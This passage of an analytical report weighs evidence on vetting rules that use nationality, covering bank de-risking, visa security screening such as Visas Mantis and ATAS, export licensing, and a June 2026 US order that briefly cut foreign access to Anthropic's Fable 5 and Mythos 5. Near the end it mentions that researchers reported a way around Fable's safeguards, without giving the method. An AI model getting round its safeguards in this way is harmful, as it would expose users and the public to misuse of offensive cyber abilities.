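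In the four years after an evaluation, a country's foreign trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%. Detection of money laundering and enforcement against it rose by 31%. The researchers found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud, though they warn that the crime data are poor and that four years may be too short to show one.

Honest exporters probably lost some of this trade, because stricter checks delay payments and make banks warier of some countries. Criminals also disguise transfers as trade, so part of the drop may have been criminal transfers that the checks stopped. The rise in investment suggests that stricter rules help some honest businesses by making a country more attractive to outside investors. The study measures trade and investment rather than rejected customers, so it can't show whether businesses were refused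 accounts or charged more for them.

Fracassi and colleagues also found that wealth and size mattered most to how well countries scored in the evaluations. They suggest that poor and small countries can't afford the large fixed costs of running such a system. A bank that treats a low score as a sign of danger may therefore be judging customers riskier partly because they live in a poor country. The score is still useful, since weak supervision can make crime easier, but it describes a government's rules and resources and is only indirect evidence of a customer's honesty.

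### Closed accounts and proven mistakes

In February 2024 the Treasury Committee of the UK House of Commons published figures showing that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 small business accounts in a year, about 2.7% of those they held. A bank may close an account because the business has stopped trading or didn't send documents, or because staff suspect a crime. We can't tell from these figures how many of the closures were wrong.

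Customers can rarely prove that a bank has made a mistake. US and UK laws forbid a bank from telling a customer that it has reported them to the authorities as suspicious, so a bank that closes an account because of that suspicion may give no useful explanation, leaving the customer with nothing specific to disprove.

Errors in matching names are an exception, because a court can compare the customer with the person on the list. The US Treasury keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others Americans may not do business with. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer ordered a credit report on him from TransUnion. The report included a warning that his name matched one on the list. A salesman refused to sell him the car, so Ramirez's wife had to buy it in her own name.

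TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried the same kind of warning during a seven-month period. The company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court ruled that only these 1,853 had suffered enough harm to claim damages over the inaccurate warnings. Even they can't all be counted as people turned away, because a business that saw a warning may still have accepted the customer.

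If 500 honest people share a first and last name with one person on the list, a check that uses only names flags all 500. If the check also compares dates of birth, there is only about a 1 in 40 chance that it flags even one of them, because adults' dates of birth are spread over roughly 20,000 days. The extra comparison takes little work when both dates are available, but entries on such lists don't always include a date of birth.

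False matches are also more likely for people whose names are common in a country with many people on the list, even though the software doesn't use nationality. Allowing for different spellings of Arabic or Russian names makes evasion harder, but it produces more false matches for people with such names.

### When caution is justified

Banks reply that some groups are riskier. Terrorist groups and people under sanctions have used all three kinds of customer named in the Treasury's strategy, as Consumer Finance Monitor notes. Under the international rules, banks must also take a customer's country into account, so a bank that ignored it could be breaking them. A bank also can't easily find out what happens to money once it reaches a country without reliable records.

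An advocate in the nonprofit sector objects in Just Security that most charities carry little risk, which the Treasury also accepts in its strategy. The point applies to other groups too. Suppose 2 in 1,000 customers from one country launder money, compared with 1 in 1,000 from another. Customers from the first country are twice as risky, although 99.8% of them are honest. The higher risk may justify checking all of them more closely, but barring them all would turn away 499 honest customers for each launderer.

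Some of these refusals are reasonable decisions about individual customers. The Treasury's definition of de-risking excludes cases where a bank carefully assessed a customer and decided it couldn't manage the risk. Just Security calls this definition too narrow, because a hasty judgement about one customer can be just as wrong as a rule against a whole class. The effect on a Somali family is also the same whether every bank applied a crude rule or each one reached the same conclusion after careful thought.

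The evidence from banks suggests that refusals follow the cost of checking more than danger, except when the risks are most alarming. Banks in the experiment refused Pakistani companies more often, but most other differences in risk hardly affected how they treated customers. Outside the experiment, the customers who lose accounts tend to be those who are expensive to check and bring in little money. Nobody has measured how much of this pattern remains after accounting for real differences in crime between large and small customers.

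### Changing what a refusal costs

If cost drives many wrongful rejections, cheaper checks should prevent some of them. In its strategy, the Treasury considers combining the payments of several small foreign banks in one institution. Suppose five banks with the same figures as the small transmitter above shared one account. They would pay $100,000 in fees, and the expected fine would be $50,000. If the bank providing the account could check it for $40,000, it would make $10,000 instead of losing $100,000 on five separate accounts. The customers would be as risky as before, and all five could lose access after a scandal at one of them.

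FATF changed its standards in February 2025. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower, and measures should be in proportion to the risk. This could lower the cost of serving small, low-risk customers. It helps charities in war zones less, because banks will probably still class them as high-risk.

The US reforms of 2025 instead targeted "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank. Federal bank regulators stopped assessing banks on it. In August 2025 an executive order told regulators to remove the idea from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused people over their politics, religion or lawful business. These changes may help customers whom banks dropped to avoid criticism, but a small money transmitter is still unprofitable for a bank if checking it costs more than it pays in fees.

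In the UK, banks must give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account opened on or after 28 April 2026, with exceptions such as suspected serious crime. This gives some customers a chance to correct a mistake or find another bank before they lose access. It doesn't help people whose applications banks reject.

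## Does nationality predict risk? Evidence from visa screening

Banks in the e-mail experiment paid little attention to most differences between countries. Governments openly use nationality to screen visa applicants, so their records are a better place to look for evidence of whether nationality predicts danger.

Those records mix two kinds of check. In an ordinary student visa interview, an officer checks whether the applicant can pay the fees, intends to study and will go home afterwards. A security check on a scientist assesses the risk that the applicant will pass sensitive knowledge to a foreign weapons programme. The security check more closely resembles vetting for AI access, and it leads to far fewer refusals.

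### Refusals over money and intent

US consular officers refused 35% of applications for the F-1, the main student visa, in 2025, up from 31% the year before, according to AcademicJobs' *The Rising Tide of Student Visa Refusals*. The rate was 9% for Europeans, 41% for Asians and 64% for Africans. BUILA, an association of British universities' international offices, reports refusal rates of 91% for Somalia and 90% for Sierra Leone. Africa has had the highest rate every year since 2015, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, according to The College Fix.

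None of these figures is a false rejection rate. Officers usually refuse students under section 214(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, for failing to show that they will leave when their studies end, and nobody follows the refused students to find out which of them would have gone home. Sierra Leonean families also have less money on average than Norwegian families, so officers who apply a test of funds will refuse a larger share of Sierra Leonean applicants even if they treat identical bank statements the same way.

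A country's refusal rate for US visitor visas can reveal little about its citizens as a whole. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*, officers refused about 3% of applicants from Oman, 16% from Norway and 22% from New Zealand. Norwegians and New Zealanders can usually visit the US without a visa, so those who apply for one are an unusual group that includes people who have lost that privilege. The base rate among applicants can therefore differ greatly from the base rate among all citizens.

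In Britain, the difference between ordinary visa refusals and security concerns is even clearer. The UK refused 4.1% of study visas in 2025, its highest rate since 2016, according to Times Higher Education's *International master's students on the up but visa refusals rise* (2026). In the six months to March 2026, ICEF Monitor reports, the rate reached 41% for Pakistanis and 26% for Bangladeshis and Ghanaians. Chinese students' approval rates, already high, rose further. Ranking countries' risk by these refusal rates would therefore put China near the bottom, even though British concern about universities has increasingly focused on China, as Fortune (2024) reported.

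### Visas Mantis

The US security check on scientists is called Visas Mantis. A consular officer starts one when an applicant's background or plans could involve a subject on the Technology Alert List, which the State Department bases on export control law. The officer temporarily refuses the visa and sends the details to Washington. Several agencies then look for signs that the applicant might transfer technology illegally, and the officer makes the final decision after hearing from them.

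GAO audited the programme twice. The first audit, *Border Security* (February 2004), found many cases that had been waiting for 60 days or more. The follow-up, *Border Security* (2005), reports that officers submitted about 20,000 cases in a year, more than half of them for Chinese applicants. Fewer than 2% of the cases, or fewer than 400 people, ended in a denied visa. Even if every denial was a mistake, the false rejection rate for final decisions would have been only about 2%.

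Delays affected far more people than denials did. In spring 2003 the average check took 67 days. Much of this time had little to do with suspicion of the applicant. The FBI took about 29 days on average to clear a case, and another six days could pass before the State Department learned of the clearance. In autumn 2003, 700 cases that the Beijing embassy sent by cable never reached the FBI, and officials took about a month to notice.

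Some applicants may not have needed the check. Consular officers had only a few minutes to decide whether to start one, and those in Beijing generally had no scientific training. A key consular official there told GAO that officers often didn't understand the entries on the Technology Alert List. For example, they didn't know whether "Communications - wireless systems, advanced" covered everybody in that business, including employees of foreign multinationals.

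The State Department set up a team of five for these cases alone and built an electronic tracking system. It also stopped waiting for the FBI to clear each case, and the other agencies agreed to answer within ten working days. By November 2004 the average wait had fallen by 52 days, to about 15. That average leaves out cases that were still open, so it may be too low, but the number of very old cases had also dropped sharply. At 20,000 cases a year, the reduction saves applicants about a million days of waiting annually.

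Most of these changes saved time without making it easier for a dangerous applicant to pass, but one involved a trade-off. In February 2005 the government extended students' clearances from one year to as long as four years, which the State Department expected to halve the caseload. The FBI had objected that it would lose track of people between checks, but it agreed after getting access to two databases used to monitor foreign visitors and students inside the country.

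GAO didn't count legitimate applicants whose visas came too late to use, though they were in effect rejected too. If 5% of the roughly 19,600 people who got visas had missed the start of a course or project, that would have been about 980 people, more than twice the number denied.

Official statistics can leave out such delays. Australia calculates its grant rate as the share of decided applications that were approved, according to Times Higher Education, so pending applications don't count. If 100 people apply and officials approve 60, reject 5 and leave 35 waiting, the grant rate is 92%. Chinese doctoral applicants, who may work on sensitive technologies, face extra scrutiny in Australia. Some have waited more than a year, yet the published figures suggest that Chinese applicants do better than most.

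### Barred because of a university

Visas Mantis examines applicants individually, whereas Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, comes much closer to a categorical exclusion. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the two main academic visas if they have studied at, worked for or received funding from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. The strategy aims to put civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates and people in fields that wouldn't contribute to the strategy are exempt.

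The proclamation names no universities or fields. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) tried to work out whom it would affect. They assumed that it covers 11 civilian universities on a US export blacklist, including seven with long-standing ties to the Chinese defence industry. Employment reports from these universities suggest that about 2,850 of their 2019 graduates went straight on to study in the US.

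That number omits people who took a job first, or whom officials would bar because of an employer or a scholarship. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore estimate, with low confidence, a total of 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. That would be 16 to 27% of the Chinese students who start US graduate degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics each year. US officials instead compared it with all of the roughly 370,000 Chinese students in the country, which gives about 1%, but the 370,000 includes undergraduates and people who arrived in earlier years.

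Many of the 3,000 to 5,000 would never appear in refusal statistics, because the estimate includes students who expect a refusal and don't apply. The visible effects are smaller. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months. The proclamation was still in force in August 2024, when Boston University's notice *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* (2021, since updated) said that many of the university's students still got visas while a few reported denials. The proclamation did stop a doctoral student who was in her fifth year in the US and working on AI in transport. The PIE News reports that she visited her family in China, couldn't get a visa to return and had to continue remotely.

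The exemption for harmless fields does little for doctoral students. In 2017, 546 graduates of the 11 universities completed US doctorates, 95% of them in science and technology, and Zwetsloot and colleagues found no clear way to separate the militarily relevant fields from the rest. The university a student attended is also a crude proxy for risk. The 11 institutions produced about 86,000 graduates in 2019. Several are among China's elite universities, and nobody knows how many students think about military ties when they enrol. The rule can bar a civil engineer who attended a listed university. It can also admit a weapons researcher from an unlisted one, because other Chinese universities have individual laboratories that do military work.

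The proclamation covers student and exchange visas, but researchers who come on a skilled worker visa appear unaffected, even if they have the same degree from the same university. A person's knowledge and loyalties don't change with the visa category, so this gap is hard to justify on security grounds.

### The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

The UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects to get a certificate before they apply for a visa. It began in 2007 as a precaution against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and now also covers advanced conventional military technology. The first two rows of the table come from a ruling by the First-tier Tribunal (Information Rights), which hears disputes over access to government information. The other rows come from the UK government's *United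 Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year and group | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, all applicants | 9,548 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 2009, all applicants | 9,862 | 94 | 0.9% |
| 2025, students | 23,999 | 997 | 4.0% |
| 2025, researchers | 4,371 | 346 | 7.3% |
| 2025, all applicants | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% |

The refusal rate is about five times what it was in 2009. The scheme now covers more subjects, and its early rules applied only to students, so officials may be refusing more people because they see more risky cases, have become stricter, or both.

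Officials consider the technology risk, which is how useful the training would be to a weapons programme, and the background risk, which concerns the applicant. A Foreign Office official told the tribunal that officials assessing the background risk consider nationality and any international measures against the applicant's country. Refused applicants can ask for a review by someone who didn't make the original decision, or apply for a different course, but the tribunal heard that they had no statutory right of appeal.

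The government has given two reasons for not publishing refusal figures by nationality. In the tribunal case, a London law centre had asked for the figures, partly to check for discrimination. The Foreign Office replied that they could reveal which countries and institutions it suspected, and the tribunal accepted that national security justified withholding them. In a later written answer to a question about Chinese applicants, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers said they don't publish the figures because the scheme is "country-agnostic".

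That description seems to conflict with the rules. Citizens of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore don't need a certificate. So if a Canadian and an Indian have the same degree and research plan, only the Indian has to apply for a certificate and can be refused one.

The scheme's delays are easier to document than its errors. In a parliamentary debate in January 2026, a minister said that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 a year, and that officials decide 98% of them within 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The other 2% is about 700 applications a year. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the debate, said that some applicants at the University of St Andrews had waited up to six months, and that a tenth of its students who needed a certificate had their start dates affected.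 The university makes no formal offer until the certificate arrives, and students can't apply for a visa without that offer. The Russell Group, which represents leading British research universities, had told her of researchers and students elsewhere who withdrew their applications and went to another country.

A check that runs on time can also harm an applicant. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was renewing his visa when his father died. He asked for permission to travel, but the answer came too late for him to attend the funeral. When he still wanted to visit his family, officials told him that he would have to restart his visa and ATAS applications if he left the UK. The Foreign Office cleared him well within its target time.

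The choice of subjects adds to the burden. In 2022, according to Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays*, the list of subjects requiring clearance included degrees in animal care, dentistry and gem studies, and the Foreign Office struggled to find experts who could say how such subjects relate to national security. A longer list makes more harmless people wait and takes up reviewers' time that riskier cases might need.

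### The student records of spring 2025

In spring 2025 US immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then terminated more than 4,700 records in SEVIS, the system that tracks foreign students. Many students and universities took a termination to mean that the student had to stop studying or working, and perhaps leave the country.

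A match showed that the police or a court had once dealt with someone with that name, and many of the cases had ended without a conviction. Under US rules, students lose their status over a crime only if they are convicted of a violent offence that carries more than a year in prison. Akshar Patel, a student in Texas, had his record terminated over a reckless driving charge that had been dropped. Documents from his lawsuit showed that an official replied "Please terminate all in SEVIS" within a day of receiving a list of 734 students that included him.

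Students sued across the country, and judges in dozens of cases ordered the government to temporarily undo terminations. On 25 April government lawyers announced that ICE would restore the records while it wrote a new policy. In May a federal judge in California barred the government from arresting students or ending their status on the same basis while the case continued.

These reversals are strong evidence that the process was wrong, but they don't show exactly how many terminations were wrongful. ICE restored the records together instead of reviewing each student, so a few of them may have had serious convictions. Officials had not read the files to check whether each match was the right person and whether the offence counted. A reader would have found Patel's dropped charge in a few minutes.

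The search didn't select people by nationality. The American Immigration Lawyers Association collected 327 reports of terminated records and revoked visas, and half of them concerned Indians, who made up a little under 30% of foreign students in the US. Reporting was voluntary, so the true share may be different. If Indians were overrepresented, this would be another case of a rule that doesn't mention nationality but affects some nationalities more than others.

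The mistakes came to light quickly because the students were already in the US and could sue. US courts generally won't review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa. If officers abroad made the same error with the same database, the applicants would have little chance of getting it corrected.

### Whole countries

In June 2025 President Trump barred or restricted entry by citizens of 19 countries, more than half of them in Africa, and halted new student visas for these citizens. A wider version covering 39 countries, including Nigeria, took effect on 1 January 2026. With limited exceptions, every legitimate student from these countries who needs a new visa loses access, whatever they plan to study.

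The government's stated reasons include terrorism, high rates of visa overstays, and foreign governments' unreliable passports and criminal records. The last reason resembles the banks' problem with customers who are expensive to check. A student from a country with a poor civil registry may be no more dangerous than anyone else, but US officials have less reliable information about them.

US policy towards Chinese students changed direction within months. In May 2025 the US announced it would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", but defined neither term. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that more than 150,000 of the 283,025 students from China and Hong Kong could be affected. In August Trump said the US would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. The danger they posed can hardly have changed that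 much in three months, so diplomacy and trade probably influenced the policy too.

### What a passport adds to field and employer

Some foreign researchers do take technology or hide who they work for. In December 2019, customs officers in Boston found 21 vials of biological material in the luggage of a Chinese cancer researcher on an exchange visa, who later pleaded guilty to lying to them about it. A month later, US prosecutors charged a former Boston University student with concealing on her visa application that she was a lieutenant in the Chinese army. She was in China by then, so the charge was not tested in court. In 2022, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that more than 50 students with links to the Chinese military had left the UK after the government tightened ATAS. The minister in the January 2026 debate pointed out that nobody can take knowledge back once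 it has been shared.

These cases justify checking scientists in sensitive fields. Using nationality in that check is justified only if it helps reviewers predict risk better than they could from an applicant's field and employer alone.

Suppose two countries each send 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 from the first country and 25 from the second come from laboratories with military ties. In both countries, 2% of applicants from those laboratories would pass on what they learn, compared with 0.02% of everyone else. The first country would therefore send about 12 dangerous applicants, and the second between two and three. Applicants from the first country are nearly five times as risky on average, but nationality doesn't help reviewers predict risk once they know which laboratory an applicant comes from.

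| Rule | Dangerous applicants stopped, out of about 14 | Harmless applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bar the first country | about 12 | about 9,990 |
| Bar the laboratories with military ties | between 10 and 11 | about 515 |

The second rule stops almost as many dangerous people as the first while wrongly rejecting about a twentieth as many harmless ones. It still wrongly rejects 98% of the laboratories' staff, so checking them individually would be better if the checks are reasonably accurate.

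Real cases fit this picture only in part. MI5 identified the 50 students by their military links, and they were about one in 3,000 of the roughly 150,000 Chinese students in the UK. Their departure doesn't prove that any of them stole anything. A passport check also misses people whose other ties matter more. In *Security screening undermines UK universities’ EDI proclamations*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, a Singaporean academic who works in China reports that a British university's screening software asked no further questions because it checked only the passport. Citizens sometimes steal secrets too. In 2021 a US jury convicted the chemist Xiaorong You, a naturalised American, of stealing secret formulas for drink-can coatings to help set up a company in China.

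The best argument for considering nationality is that field and employer can be hard to verify. If the charge against the former Boston University student is true, a check that relied on her own account of her employer would have failed, but her passport was much harder to fake. Chinese law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the authorities can pressure relatives at home. Two graduates of the same laboratory could therefore pose different risks if only one is a Chinese citizen. But the pressure also depends on where a person's family and career are, and reviewers can ask about both directly.

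Counting convictions by nationality wouldn't settle whether nationality predicts risk, because investigators find more cases where they look harder. From 2018 to 2022, for example, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to look specifically for theft that benefited China. The outcome test described earlier would have the same problem.

Visas Mantis is the closest thing to a large-scale test. Officers selected applicants for review mainly by field, and China and Russia accounted for about three-quarters of the cases. After agencies reviewed the individual files, more than 98% of the applicants got their visas. So even a sensitive field and a suspect nationality together rarely gave officials enough reason to refuse. Officials may have missed some dangerous applicants, and GAO gives no denial rates by nationality, so the figures can't show whether a Chinese physicist was riskier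 than an Indian one with a similar career.

No government has published a comparison of applicants who have the same field and employer but different nationalities. Without one, the evidence supports using nationality to decide whose employment and funding to check more carefully. It gives much less support to the country bans, which refuse people before anyone has checked them, or to US limits on teaching controlled knowledge to Iranians. The Foreign Office could make part of the comparison from its ATAS files, without naming any country, by reporting how much nationality changes the chance of refusal among applicants with the same field and employer. That would measure how much weight officials give to nationality. Testing whether that weight is justified would also require following the people they approved.

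## Does licensing case by case spare legitimate users? Evidence from export controls

Export officials judge each transaction separately, and the buyer's country is only one factor they consider. In principle, this should spare many of the harmless people whom a nationality rule turns away.

### How officials decide on a licence

A US exporter first checks whether its product needs a licence. The Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, and gives at least one of 14 reasons for controlling each item, according to *BIS Best Data Practices* from Georgetown University's CSET. Products that aren't on the list usually need no licence, unless the buyer, destination country or intended use is restricted.

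An exporter who needs a licence tells the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Officials might readily approve a high-grade pump for a Canadian drug factory, ask questions if the buyer is an unknown trading company in Dubai, and refuse to license the same pump for a missile laboratory. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. The law requires the government to decide each application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days.

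Officials can approve the licence, often with conditions on how the buyer may use the item, or deny it. They can also return the application without action if the exporter supplies too little information or supplies it too late, or if the export turns out not to need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases most licensing decisions on documents. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it completed 1,840 checks on users abroad in the 2025 fiscal year, but only 54 of them before the goods shipped. The other 1,786 checks give BIS information about what accepted applicants did afterwards, which most vetting systems lack, but they don't help an honest buyer whose paperwork looked inadequate.

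### Deemed exports

US law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the US. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the employer may first need a licence to export to India. The rule uses a person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes it, so an Iranian-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Much university research is also exempt, because the controls don't cover results that researchers are free to publish.

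Only the employer can apply for the licence. An employer with two equally good candidates may hire the one who doesn't need a licence. The other candidate then loses the job because of the control, but no refusal is recorded.

### Approvals, returns and delays

The table shows recent US figures. A dash means that the source for that row doesn't give the number.

| Applications | Number | Approved | Average time |
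|---|---|---|---|
| All destinations, fiscal year 2023 | nearly 38,000 | 85% | 38 days |
| All destinations, 2024 | – | – | 60 days |
| All destinations, 2025 | about 30,500 | – | 62 days |
| China, fiscal years 2018–22 | 4,553 in 2022 | 73% | – |
| Chips for Canada, Japan, the UK and other allies, first half of 2025 | – | – | 76 days |

The 2023 and chip figures come from Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, whose source for the chip figure was an industry association. BIS's latest annual report gives a total and an average time for 2025 but doesn't break decisions down by outcome or destination.

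CSET calculates that BIS approved about 92% of the Chinese applications it decided, but only about 73% if returned applications are included. So out of every 100 applications, BIS approved about 73, denied about 6 and returned about 21. An exporter can reapply after a return, but may lose the customer in the meantime.

China's 73% is lower than the 85% for all destinations, but the gap is weak evidence that officials judge Chinese buyers more harshly than others buying the same thing. The two figures cover different years and probably different kinds of goods. In 2022, China accounted for 12% of applications and 61% of their value, so the average application for China was worth about 12 times as much as the average for other destinations. CSET also warns that BIS's totals mix sensitive items with harmless ones.

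Britain publishes more data. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* (2026) gives licensing decisions for 2025 country by country, so outsiders can calculate refusal rates for each destination. The 5 May version is the one to use, because the first lacked some rows and the second had misaligned outcomes. Britain also publishes totals for the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, its nearest equivalent to deemed export licensing. The scheme refused 4.5% of applicants in 2025. BIS's annual report has no matching figure for foreign staff and students.

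American exporters complain more about waiting than about denials. Senators wrote in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff and that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. BIS says in its annual report that the average wait of 62 days is well within the 90-day limit, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. The average had already risen to 60 days in 2024, according to BIS's figures, so the recent loss of staff can't explain most of the increase.

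As with Visas Mantis, the average leaves out open cases, so it may exclude the longest waits. If officials settle 90 applications in 60 days each and leave ten others waiting for two years, the published average is 60 days, but including the ten would raise it to 127 days. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies doing business in China, surveyed its members and found applications pending for one to two years. Most of the companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months.

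### The applications nobody makes

Applying for a licence is slow and expensive, so most exporters who expect a denial don't apply. CSET makes this point about China, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS has said the same about sales to companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations.

As in the earlier example of small institutions, the denial rate leaves out people who give up, so it could fall after officials become stricter, even as more people go without access. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and that the bureau granted only 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. BIS calls the earlier practice "rubber-stamping", and some of the refused sales may well have been dangerous. But BIS doesn't give the number of applications it received for these companies, so the 16 could reflect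 denials, long delays or exporters who stopped applying.

### Three rules for Iranians

Governments have tried both bans and individual decisions on Iranians, with mixed results.

In 2008 the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and from master's courses in subjects that could help Iran build nuclear weapons or missiles, unless the government granted an exemption. It was carrying out a resolution in which the UN Security Council asked states to prevent such training. A group that included Dutch-Iranian dual nationals sued. In December 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the state, because the government hadn't adequately justified singling people out by nationality and could have complied with the resolution in other ways. The court left the government free to check students in these subjects by other means.

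Norway decided case by case. In 2014 its authorities refused or withdrew residence permits for a number of Iranian students and researchers, many of them at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim, after the security police advised that what they learned might help Iran's weapons programmes. Several replied that their research was purely civilian, and some went to court. Individual review let officials consider each person's actual research, but applicants had to argue against intelligence assessments that they could see only in part. Officials who start from the view that an Iranian in materials science is a risk can review each case separately and still refuse every such applicant.

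GitHub, an American site where programmers store and share code, obtained a single licence covering all developers in Iran. US sanctions had led it to restrict accounts there in 2019, including access to private projects. On 5 January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had licensed it to offer them its full service. A sanctions licence is legally different from an export licence, but this one is relevant because GitHub applied once and every developer in Iran benefited without having to prove anything. Developers would have had little hope of getting licences individually, since a lawyer alone would have cost more than the account was worth. However, a licence this broad doesn't separate harmless users from dangerous ones, so it suits a service where most of the possible harm is small.

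### The order of 12 June 2026

The export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came within days of their release. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive security work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter three days later.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it sent either model abroad or gave access to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It didn't formally ban anyone. Under the export rules, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a French student in Boston use Fable, unless the student had a green card.

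Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Checking would have been hard for its business customers too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice from the law firm Greenberg Traurig to its clients, warned that a company could break the rules through a foreign contractor or an internal tool that automatically sent staff questions to Fable.

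Some of Anthropic's earliest partners, however, kept access to the older version, Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that they included the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco.

The ban also applied to allied governments. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month (Rieger, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, 2026).

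ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access that Anthropic had promised but not yet given, though news reports often listed it among those cut off. Anthropic made the offer in late May, and in early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency couldn't yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still negotiating conditions when the order arrived.

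### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list named more than 100 US companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies, according to an unnamed source cited in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

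After the second letter, access depended largely on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A French engineer at an American bank on the approved list could now use Mythos 5, but an equally qualified French engineer at ENISA could not. Neither the letter nor Anthropic explained how officials had chosen the organisations.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic promised to search for security problems itself, contribute to standards for later models, and alert officials to malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

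| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, with their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations |
| September | The public worldwide | ENISA too |

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The controls lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited more than three months, so the controls explain only part of the delay. Negotiations over the terms may explain much of the rest. By contrast, ENISA got OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

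In June, on the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT‑5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It said it had given officials the partners' names. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. It acknowledged that Sol could pose unforeseen risks, especially if combined with other tools. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected wider access within weeks. Users outside the group had nothing to apply for, so nobody could record them as refused.

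OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary under an executive order of 2 June. A few weeks later, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers who heard this might not feel free to refuse to cooperate.

### Was the danger real?

The government feared that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Mythos can find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and officials said Anthropic failed to take the warning seriously. If this method had given anyone with a Fable account the full abilities of Mythos, every day of delay would have mattered, and officials could reasonably have acted before sorting out the details. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that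 the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and Fable to return as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026).

Outside lawyers accepted part of this case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found public evidence for a risk from foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported abilities, but no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for every foreigner. The legal provision that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and is unrelated to users such as a Canadian hospital.

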